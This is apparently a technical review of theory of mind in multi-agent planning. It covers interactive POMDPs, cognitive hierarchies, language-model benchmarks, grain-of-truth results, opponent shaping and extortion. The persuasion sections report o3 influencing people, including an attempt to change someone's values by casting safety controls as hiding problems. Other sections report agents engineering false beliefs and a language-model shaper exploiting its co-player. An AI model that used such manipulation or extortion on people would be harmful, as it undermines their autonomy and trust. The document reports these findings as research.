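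Whether a refusal is worthwhile also depends on how many rounds remain. A receiver who refuses an offer of 0.1 in the first round loses 0.1, but if the refusal leads the sender to offer 0.2 instead of 0.1 in each of the remaining eleven rounds, the receiver gains 1.1 before discounting. In the last round, the same refusal only loses the receiver 0.1, because there are no later offers to influence.

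An action tends to affect distant rounds less, because the co-player keeps revising its beliefs in response to newer actions. Alon and colleagues note that when the agents share a goal, influencing a co-player's beliefs often just means revealing something useful. The same calculation can favour a misleading action when the agents' goals conflict.

### What the calculation costs

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) gives three reasons why solving interactive POMDPs takes a prohibitive amount of computation: the number of interactive states, the number of possible futures, and the nesting of beliefs, which makes the other two worse.

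The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the planning horizon. In the two-agent tiger game, the agent has three actions and can receive six observations (a growl from the left or right, combined with a creak from the left, a creak from the right or silence), so each step multiplies the number of futures by 18. There are 5,832 possible futures after three steps and about 3.6 trillion after ten.

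The number of interactive states grows with the number of agents, since each state includes a model of every co-player. With two possible positions for the tiger and ten possible models per co-player, there are 20 interactive states with one co-player, 200 with two and 2,000 with three.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that if the agent considers at most M models at each level, the number of planning problems (POMDPs) it has to solve grows in proportion to M to the power of the order. With ten models at each level, that is roughly 10 POMDPs for order 1, 100 for order 2 and 1,000 for order 3. Even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. No known method solves every finite-horizon POMDP in a reasonable time, and no program can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP exactly.

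### Sampling and cognitive hierarchies

One remedy is to consider only a sample of the possibilities. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent the agent's belief by a set of particles. Each particle contains a guess about the world and a guess about the co-player, whose own beliefs may consist of further particles. At every step, the program predicts the co-player's action in each particle, then updates the world and the co-player's beliefs to match. It weights each particle by how likely that particle makes the agent's actual observation, and draws a new set in proportion to these weights. Guesses that fit the observations badly soon disappear, so the program computes mainly with plausible ones.

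Particles reduce the number of interactive states the agent must consider, but not the number of futures. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz therefore also sampled the observations the agent was likely to receive and planned only for those. Together these methods greatly reduced computation, but the number of particles still grew exponentially with the depth of nesting. A program that uses 100 particles at each level needs 10,000 for two levels and a million for three. They also derived limits on the error only for agents with a single level of nesting. In the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues could let the order-1 receiver search through the possible futures, but they used a sampling method for an order-2 sender, even though the game had only two players and twelve rounds.

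Another remedy is to use a simpler model of the co-players. In a level-k model, level 0 acts at random or follows a simple rule, and each higher level plays a best response to the level just below it. These levels correspond to orders of theory of mind. A cognitive hierarchy is similar but allows for co-players at different levels. An agent at level 3 expects a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, usually in proportions given by a Poisson distribution. The distribution's one parameter, λ, is the average level in the population. If λ is 1.5, the level-3 agent expects about 28% of co-players to be at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2.

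In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the agent learns λ while it plays. It starts with two numbers, a and b, whose ratio a/b is its initial estimate. After watching a co-player for m rounds, it increases a by the sum of the co-player's apparent levels in those rounds and b by m, then uses the new ratio as its estimate. With a = 3 and b = 2, the estimate starts at 1.5, and four rounds of level-2 play raise it to 11/6, or about 1.83. This is much easier than tracking a whole hierarchy of beliefs, but it assumes that the agent can tell which level produced each move. Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so different levels must often choose the same one.

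An exact best response to a mixture of levels would still require solving a POMDP. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut called QMDP. For each level, the agent calculates how good each action would be if it knew the co-player was at that level. It then averages the results, weighted by how probable it thinks each level is. The number of planning problems grows linearly with the number of levels instead of exponentially, but the agent must solve them again whenever its estimate changes. Zhu and colleagues left experiments for later work, so how well the framework performs is unknown.

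The shortcut has a serious drawback in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. QMDP in effect assumes that the agent will know the co-player's type by the next round, so it assigns no value to finding out. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that its co-player plays tit-for-tat. QMDP rates cooperating now at 33.6 points, because it assumes the agent will exploit an unconditional cooperator from the next round on, and rates defecting now at 33.4. The agent therefore cooperates, learns nothing, and repeats this choice for the same reason in every later round. It ends up with 30 points, when the test would have earned it 33.1 on average. Here the failure to investigate happens to protect an unconditional cooperator, but in a different game it could just as easily prevent the agent from discovering that a co-player is willing to help.

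### What extra orders buy

The 2013 simulations by de Weerd and colleagues give some idea of whether deeper reasoning is worth the effort. Each agent had a learning speed between 0, at which it never learned, and 1, at which it considered only the co-player's latest move. Pairs of agents played rock-paper-scissors in series of 20 consecutive games, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 series. In the bidding game with five tokens, pairs played 50 series of 50 consecutive games. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning neither side has an advantage.

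| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Bidding game |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 against order 0 | Order 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Order 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Order 2 against order 1 | Order 2 wins by a slightly smaller margin | Order 2 wins, but its average score is 0.13 lower than order 1's against order 0 |
| Order 3 against order 2 | Order 3 scores above 0.5 only if its opponent never learns | Order 3 scores above 0.1 only if its opponent never learns |
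| Order 4 against order 3 | The faster learner tends to win | Usually a tie on average |

How the agents adapt explains the limited benefit of deep reasoning in rock-paper-scissors better than the game's small number of moves does. De Weerd and colleagues first suspected the number of moves, but a version with five showed almost the same pattern. When an order-3 agent meets an order-2 opponent, both begin with simple reasoning and gradually move to higher orders as these predict better. Once the order-3 agent reasons one step beyond what its opponent can model, all the opponent's predictions fail, so it loses confidence in theory of mind and returns to order-0 play. The order-3 agent drops to order 1 to exploit this, but the opponent can model order 1 and recovers. The opponent's constant changes of strategy make it hard to predict, even for an agent that can reason more deeply.

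The advantage of theory of mind also depends on opponents being predictable. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each move loses to two others, an opponent may have two equally good replies, and the agents with theory of mind generally gained less. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, additional experiments suggested that remembering more of an opponent's past behaviour helps an agent more than modelling the opponent's mind. But the model of the opponent doesn't have to be very accurate. The agents always assumed that their opponents learned at the same speed as they did, which was usually false but did little harm to their performance in rock-paper-scissors.

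In negotiation, second-order theory of mind has a clearer use. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, by De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, simulates Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured tiles by handing in chips of the same colours. As in their 2022 game, two rivals made offers to a responder. The simulations covered every pairing of orders 0 to 4, using the same 10,000 random situations for each. Order-1 agents always did better than order-0 agents. Against an order-0 rival, they also did better than agents of orders 2, 3 and 4, which overestimated the rival.

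Deeper reasoning helped against rivals with theory of mind. In one example, an order-2 agent realises that its rival will consider the responder's wishes and make her a generous offer. If the agent matches that offer, it gains 40 points half the time, for an average of 20. If it offers her more, it can expect a guaranteed gain of 30, so it makes the higher offer. An order-1 agent would have expected its rival to ignore the responder's wishes, and so would have missed the reason to be generous. The benefit of deeper reasoning again diminished beyond the second order.

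When two parties bargained back and forth without knowing each other's goals, order-1 agents kept negotiations from failing, but a stubborn order-0 partner could take most of the benefit by waiting for them to concede. Order-2 agents usually gained more than their order-1 partners.

If an agent considers ten models at each level, moving from order 2 to order 3 makes planning take about ten times as much computation, and in these simulations it improved results very little. The results come from small games between agents built on similar principles, so they do not show that order 2 is always enough. Alon (2026) observes in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that even cognitive hierarchies remain computationally demanding, and considers it unsolved how an agent should match its depth of reasoning to its partner and situation.

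## Whether language model agents plan with what they know about others

An interactive POMDP always uses its model of the co-player, because the formula that picks its action includes the model's prediction. A language model has no such formula. It answers questions about a co-player and chooses its moves in separate outputs, and nothing guarantees that a move depends on an earlier answer.

The story of Sally and Anne can illustrate three abilities worth separating. The first is answering a question about a mind, such as where Sally thinks the marble is. The second is predicting an action, such as where she will look. The third, planning theory of mind, is choosing an action because of its effect on a mind. For example, an agent that wants Sally to look in the basket must get her out of the room before it moves the marble.

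A model can answer both questions about Sally without understanding how beliefs cause behaviour. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to give the right prediction. The test also supplies the relevant facts and draws attention to Sally's belief, whereas an agent with a goal of its own has to notice that somebody's belief matters, find out what that person believes, and work out which of its actions would change that belief.

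### Predicting a move and ignoring the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, including their beliefs and intentions. They argue that functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to a particular partner, is what matters in practice. They measure it by regret, the reward a best response would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over all rounds.

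In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, so a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1 per round, meaning it scores about 1 point less than the best possible play. LLAMA-2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the program's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97. If it had played the winning reply to each of its predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. The actual regret was 0.54 for Mixtral 8x7B, another early open model, and 0.08 for a basic learning program that keeps a table of past results.

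Putting the prediction into the prompt did not solve the problem. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.64 when given predictions that were 92% accurate. Llama 3 70B (2024) had a regret of 0.24 even when the researchers told it the opponent's actual next move. The researchers recommend testing models in interactive games, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the problem as a "knowing-doing gap".

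A model can also play well without predicting its opponents' moves well. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, had a regret of only 0.07 against the fixed opponents, although it predicted just 64% of their moves. It was less reliable when the opponent reacted to it. Against a tit-for-tat opponent in rock-paper-scissors, its regret was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the basic program, but in a coordination game it beat the basic program with both kinds of partner.

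Functional theory of mind requires less than planning theory of mind. An agent that always plays paper against a program that always plays rock has found the best response, but it has not changed what the program believes or does.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer questions about what their partners know and how well they act on it. Two or more agents work in a simulated house. Each has private information, access to only some of the rooms and a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, the seven models averaged 45.0% on the questions but completed only about 5% of the tasks in a single attempt. No model completed any of these tasks in all three attempts. In one typical failure, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

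However, a program generated the hard tasks from examples, and GPT-5.4 and two other models had already failed 90% of those examples. For the standard tasks, that share was 80%, and five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering. Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of these tasks and scored 27.5% on the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. OpenAI's older o3 was worse at acting, as expected, scoring 12.5% compared with 34.2% for answering. The study is good evidence that current benchmarks for answering cannot replace tests of acting, but weak evidence that models are generally worse at acting.

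### The MindGames persuasion task

Moore and colleagues designed MindGames to test planning theory of mind directly. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal affects three attributes, such as development speed and public trust, which makes nine facts. The persuader has all nine, but the target lacks four. The target is a program with fixed preferences that always picks the proposal that best satisfies them, given the facts it has. It answers questions about its facts and preferences but doesn't reveal them unasked, and the persuader cannot lie to it.

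The target starts out preferring a proposal that the persuader does not want. If it learned everything, it would switch to another one that the persuader does not want. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and keep back two others. A persuader that reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. The researchers rounded this up to 10% for their chance baseline.

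In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, so it can win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, it has to ask first. The 124 human participants won 29% of hidden games and 22% of revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, won 78% of revealed games but did not do significantly better than the 10% baseline in hidden ones. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, winning about 70% of revealed games. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models did badly in both conditions.

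In the conversations, o1-preview revealed facts before it could know which ones would help. Its first message in a hidden game revealed 2.3 facts on average. People revealed 0.5 and asked more questions. In POMDP terms, o1-preview could plan well from a known state but did not gather the information it needed to identify the state. The human results also need some caution, because many participants seem to have struggled with the rules. Some never won while others won every game, and seeing the target's mind did not help people.

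### Persuading people without modelling them

Language models are very good at changing people's minds, which is odd if they cannot plan with what they know about others. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, investigated this with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They repeated the game against the program, then replaced the program with people who were assigned preferences to act on, and finally with people who acted on their own preferences. The results for humans playing against the program come from the 2025 study.

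| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Humans | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | Humans | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | Humans | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 had the same weakness as o1-preview. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed games. The samples were small, with the 94% figure coming from 18 games. The researchers also excluded about 60% of the games with human targets, mostly because the target had not started with the proposal that best fitted their preferences.

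Both findings can hold because a persuader can win over a person in several ways that don't work on the program. People volunteer what they want to know and what they care about, so the persuader has less need to ask. A person could also switch as a courtesy when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice. People can also change what they value. In one conversation, o3 seemed to try to change a person's values by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

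To see how much this mattered, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after reading the messages that o3 sent to people with assigned preferences. In hidden games, o3's messages persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. o3 revealed 4.4 facts per game and asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times. The messages that human persuaders sent to people would also have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People's results against the program show that they can take another mind into account when they have to, but they mostly don't with a cooperative partner.

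In 81% of games, the choices made by targets with assigned preferences served those preferences as well as the program's choices would have, and in the other 19% they served them better, so these targets were not simply fooled either. A model's success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that it has planning theory of mind, and its failure in MindGames is no reason to think it cannot influence people.

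Moore and colleagues believe that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves. This fits the results, but they acknowledge that other explanations do too. o3 may be bad at multi-step planning in general, or it may have learned from human conversation to expect a more helpful partner than the program.

### Changing beliefs by acting

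*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test in which an agent must influence what characters believe without talking to them. The agent receives a list of goals for the characters' beliefs. It pursues them by moving characters and objects between rooms, putting objects in containers or changing an object's state. Characters go where the agent sends them and believe only what they have seen.

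Suppose the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room, when it is in the reception. The agent can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop to the reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals, or require one character to have a belief about another's belief, which takes second-order theory of mind.

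There were 600 tasks, and 440 of them involved at least one false belief. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goals had already come about, and asked the models questions about who believed what. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The results on the false-belief tasks were:

| | Answering | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 10% | 0.2% |
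| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 77% | 80% |
| Humans | not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but the worst of the four newer models at acting. For GPT-5, the two abilities were almost unrelated from task to task. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it got wrong. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format. GPT-5's success rate also varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base, which may mean that the model relies partly on verbal associations.

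GPT-5's 80% result shows that a language model can choose actions for their effect on beliefs, at least in a simple world. It doesn't show that newer models have overcome the weakness that MindGames exposed, because the task doesn't test whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger the right questions. The agent controls everything the characters see, so it never has to find out what they believe, and they do whatever it tells them. In this respect the task resembles the revealed condition, where o1-preview and o3 were already better than people.

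### Giving an agent explicit hypotheses

If a model does not reliably use what it knows about others, a developer can build a program around it that makes it do so. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) did this with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 in *Hypothetical Minds*. They tested the agent in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds where agents walk around, collect resources and interact with co-players whose strategies they don't know.

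The program asks GPT-4 to write a hypothesis about a co-player's strategy in plain language, such as "always plays rock". GPT-4 then uses each of the leading hypotheses separately to predict what the co-player will do next. A correct prediction earns the hypothesis a reward r of 1, and a wrong one earns it −1. Its value V then moves 30% of the way towards that reward:

new V = V + 0.3 × (r − V).

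Once a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it and stops looking for others. A hypothesis that starts at 0 passes this threshold after four correct predictions in a row, rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76. A single mistake puts it back below the threshold, since even a value of 1 would fall to 0.4. The program then asks GPT-4 for a new hypothesis and shows it the best earlier ones to refine. This is a rough substitute for Bayes' rule that doesn't require anyone to list the possible strategies beforehand.

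Cross and colleagues compared the agent with three other ways of running GPT-4 as an agent, and with OPRE, a system trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. Averaged over all the co-players in each world, the rewards were:

| World | Hypothetical Minds | Best other GPT-4 agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, two players | 44.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
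| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players | 14.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Shared kitchen | 518.0 | 383.7 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 40.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

Hypothetical Minds' gains were largest against co-players with a fixed habit. Against one that always played paper, it earned 59.6, while the best other GPT-4 agent earned 13.2. The gains were smaller against a co-player that always chose the move that would have beaten the agent's last one. An agent can exploit this co-player by anticipating how its own move will affect the co-player's next one. Hypothetical Minds earned 23.2 against it, and its closest rival earned 21.1. In the kitchen, Hypothetical Minds gained far more from modelling a skilled partner than from modelling an unhelpful one.

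The agent came closest to planning theory of mind in the prisoner's dilemma. Against some co-players that defected at first but would switch to tit-for-tat, it defected until they switched, then cooperated. OPRE still did better overall, even though it was worse at recognising strategies. Cross and colleagues think OPRE collected resources more efficiently, while GPT-4 often walked across the map for something it could have picked up nearby.

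### Do the tests underestimate the models?

One objection to the negative results is that they reflect poor prompts rather than the model's ability. The 2025 MindGames study provides some support for this. When Moore and colleagues showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, it won 60% of games in which the target's mental state was hidden. When they made it choose explicitly on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80%, about as many as when it could see the target's mental state. Each test had only 20 games, but the effect is too large to dismiss. The model could evidently use the target's answers, but seldom asked questions without this kind of prompting.

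But help of this kind doesn't always work. Hinting that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences did not improve o1-preview's results. Models without long reasoning asked many more questions in some versions of the game but still won no more often. Riemer and colleagues gave Llama 3 three examples of ideal reasoning, which nearly halved its regret in rock-paper-scissors but tripled it in the prisoner's dilemma.

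It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the people who set up the task. In Hypothetical Minds, the designers wrote the rules of each game into the prompt and decided that the agent should form and test hypotheses. The combined system has an ability that GPT-4 alone showed only inconsistently. Moore and colleagues argue that their comparison is fair because people received the same instructions as the models and no examples. But Slater and colleagues also helped their human participants, giving them a drag-and-drop display after a text-only trial went unexpectedly badly.

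Which score matters depends on what it will be used for. A company that wants to know how its agent will treat customers should test the agent in the setup it will deploy. Someone worried about manipulation should look at the best result that any prompt or program can produce, because a malicious user will look for it too. For o1-preview, that result was 80% rather than roughly chance. These scores are probably out of date, because MindGames tested models only up to o3 and Hypothetical Minds only up to GPT-4, and developers have since released much more capable models.

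## Planning among agents that learn and predict each other

In most of those tests, the co-player had fixed preferences or a fixed way of playing, so an agent that had understood it once could keep relying on that knowledge. A co-player that learns may change before the agent can act on what it has observed. If the co-player also models the agent, each one's best plan depends on what the other plans.

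Standard reinforcement learning copes badly with other agents that learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes it as retrospective, meaning that the agent does more of what worked in the past, which makes sense only if the future resembles the past. Two agents that learn this way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. Each finds that defection earns a higher reward against the other's current behaviour, and neither takes into account that its defections are teaching the other to defect.

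### Why no finite order is enough

An interactive POMDP can model a co-player that learns, but not one that reasons as deeply as the agent does, because an agent that can model another of order k is by definition of at least order k + 1. So when two agents of finite order meet, at least one lacks a correct model of the other, and if their orders are equal, both do.

Suppose two order-1 agents in rock-paper-scissors have both mostly played paper. Each expects the other to play scissors and therefore plays rock, so both predictions are wrong. Bayes' rule cannot correct them because neither agent's list of possible co-player types includes order-1 agents.

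Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy does not solve the problem. Suppose agent 1's best strategy is missing from agent 2's list, and agent 2 adds it. This changes agent 2's beliefs, so its own best strategy may now be one that is missing from agent 1's list. If agent 1 adds that strategy, its best strategy may change as well, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best strategies of agents who use that same list.

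### The grain-of-truth problem

An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to the strategies its co-players actually use. That probability can be tiny because evidence accumulates fast. If the true strategy starts with a probability of one in a million and makes each observed move twice as likely as the alternatives do, about 20 moves raise its probability to 50%.

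The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that a grain of truth is enough for agents to learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game, provided they know their own payoffs, see each other's moves and always play a best response to their beliefs. Their play then gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. It is hard to find a set of strategies, larger than a toy example, that meets the grain-of-truth condition.

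*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a toy example that uses a list of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round or until the co-player defects, then defects forever. An agent that expects such a co-player can always find a best response on the list, so the grain of truth condition holds. Two such agents eventually either cooperate forever or defect forever.

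If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the list no longer always contains a best response. Once both agents have defected, an agent that suspects the other is playing tit-for-tat may want to restart cooperation by cooperating first. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, this is worthwhile if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 6%. But no strategy on the list does this, because tit-for-tat copies the last defection and the others never cooperate again after a defection.

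The economist John Nachbar showed that larger lists face a general obstacle in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where no single move is always best. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise the result as a conflict between four requirements:

- The agents learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping two moves, give another strategy on the list.
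- Every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart on the list, which only makes moves that the randomised one makes reasonably often.
- Every agent can find a nearly best response on the list.

Leike and colleagues got around this by giving up the third requirement. Their list contains every strategy that a computer can carry out, as well as the best responses of agents who use the list. To build it, they imagine that all agents can consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers whether a given program will produce a certain output with a probability above some number p. The program may consult the oracle too, so it could ask which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other one, making any fixed answer wrong. The oracle therefore answers such a question at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program produces each output half the time,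 and neither answer is wrong.

When agents do not know the rules of the game either, a grain of truth is no longer enough. An agent may wrongly believe that some action would be disastrous, avoid it, and so never discover its mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. They proved that such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three 2016 authors, acknowledge that the earlier paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply the missing proof.

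These results show that mutual prediction is logically possible, but they are far from a usable method. A computer can only approximate the oracle, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The proofs also assume that all agents share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Agents that reach an equilibrium may still fail to cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

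### Opponent shaping and extortion

An agent that can predict how a co-player will learn can also influence what that co-player learns. Opponent shaping means acting to steer how a learning co-player changes its behaviour. An agent can do this openly, without deception, by making some of the co-player's actions more rewarding than others.

The best-known early method is learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let θ₁ be a number that controls the agent's behaviour and θ₂ one that controls the co-player's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction increases V₁. LOLA assumes that the co-player is about to take a learning step of size η, and adds a second term:

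change in θ₁ ∝ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much the agent would gain if the co-player changed its behaviour. The last factor is how much a change in the agent's own behaviour alters the co-player's incentive to change.

For example, suppose the agent cooperates with probability q after the co-player has cooperated, and never cooperates after the co-player has defected. The co-player cooperates with probability y in every round. With the usual payoffs and q and y both at 0.5, the first term is −0.75, so an ordinary learner would lower q and reciprocate less often. The other two factors are both 3, so the second term is 9η. If η is above about 0.08, the agent raises q instead and becomes more like tit-for-tat.

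Two LOLA agents trained together in the prisoner's dilemma learned tit-for-tat, as Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) recount in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. But the method requires the co-player's learning rule, accounts for only the co-player's next learning step, and relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate. Its assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each models the other as an ordinary learner.

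Shaping can also serve extortion. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores:

agent's score − 1 = χ × (co-player's score − 1),

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a number above 1 that the agent chooses. Whatever the co-player does, the agent gains χ times as much as the co-player does from any improvement on mutual defection. With χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after mutual defection. A co-player that wants the highest score for itself can do no better than always cooperate. It then averages 1.91 points per round and the extorter 3.73. The co-player accepts the unfair split because resisting would bring it even less.

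### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate through extortion, without being told how their co-players learn. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

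The agents were small neural networks that could see everything that had happened in the current episode. They played half of their training episodes against another learning agent. In the other half, they faced a simple program with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they had, so they had to infer this from the co-player's moves.

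The researchers tried two learning methods, A2C, which is a standard form of reinforcement learning, and predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the agent's own actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and shifts towards actions that lead to better results. With both methods, learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 training runs with different random seeds.

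To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random programs. It learned to work out what sort of program it faced and switch to a best response within the same episode. This is in-context learning, meaning that the agent's behaviour adapts while its network stays the same.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by behaving in ways that made the frozen agent adapt towards cooperation and then taking more than an equal share.
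3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each made cooperation the more profitable choice for the other, and both adapted to what was profitable. They cooperated more as an episode went on, and further training reinforced the change.

In the full experiment, these effects occur together. The random programs give agents a reason to adapt, adapting makes them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion pushes both towards cooperation.

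Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of an episode whether it faced another learner or a program and, if it was a program, gave the agent the program's probabilities, so the agent didn't need to infer anything from its co-player's moves. In the other, the agents trained only against another learner, so they had no reason to develop a general ability to adapt. The first is the cleaner test, because the second also changed PPI's initial training data from games between random programs to purely random moves.

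The third stage was less reliable than the overall result suggests. Pairs of A2C extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Partway through training, the agents also often defected against programs whose responses did not resemble tit-for-tat.

### Shaping language model agents

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another that is still learning. Both agents ran on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. The ordinary learner updated its network after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt also included a count of every outcome so far, so it could learn how its behaviour in one episode affected what the learner did in later ones.

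They used several games. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, going straight pays best if the other driver swerves, but a crash costs both of them 5 points. In a stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 points each, but one who goes for it alone gets nothing. The average rewards per round after training were:

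| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A lone defector got 4 points in this version of the prisoner's dilemma, so the shaper earned almost the maximum. The learner fared worse than a victim of Press and Dyson's extortion, which leaves a cooperating co-player with more than it would get from mutual defection. With these payoffs, such an extorter could never earn more than 3.67. The learner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 point per round by always defecting, but it got 0.10. The shaper evidently exploited weaknesses in how the learner learned, as well as its pursuit of higher reward.

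It began by cooperating often, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. Simply giving an ordinary learner a count of outcomes within each episode did not have this effect. Both players still earned 1 point.

The same training method can help both sides. In 90% of the stag hunts between ordinary learners, both settled for the safer hare, but when a learner played with a shaper, both consistently hunted the stag. In the last game in the table, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 but left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Two ordinary learners with these payoffs still defected and earned 1 each. The shaper taught the learner to cooperate, and the shaper earned 5.88 and the learner 2.86. Much of the gap between their scores comes from the raised reward, because the shaper would also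 have earned about 3 under the original payoffs.

This is weak evidence that a selfish shaper would choose to cooperate, because the bonus removed any gain from exploiting a cooperator. A shaper must be willing to withhold cooperation to get the learner to cooperate, so rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs did not work either. Its best move was then to cooperate whatever the learner did, and the learner's best reply was to defect.

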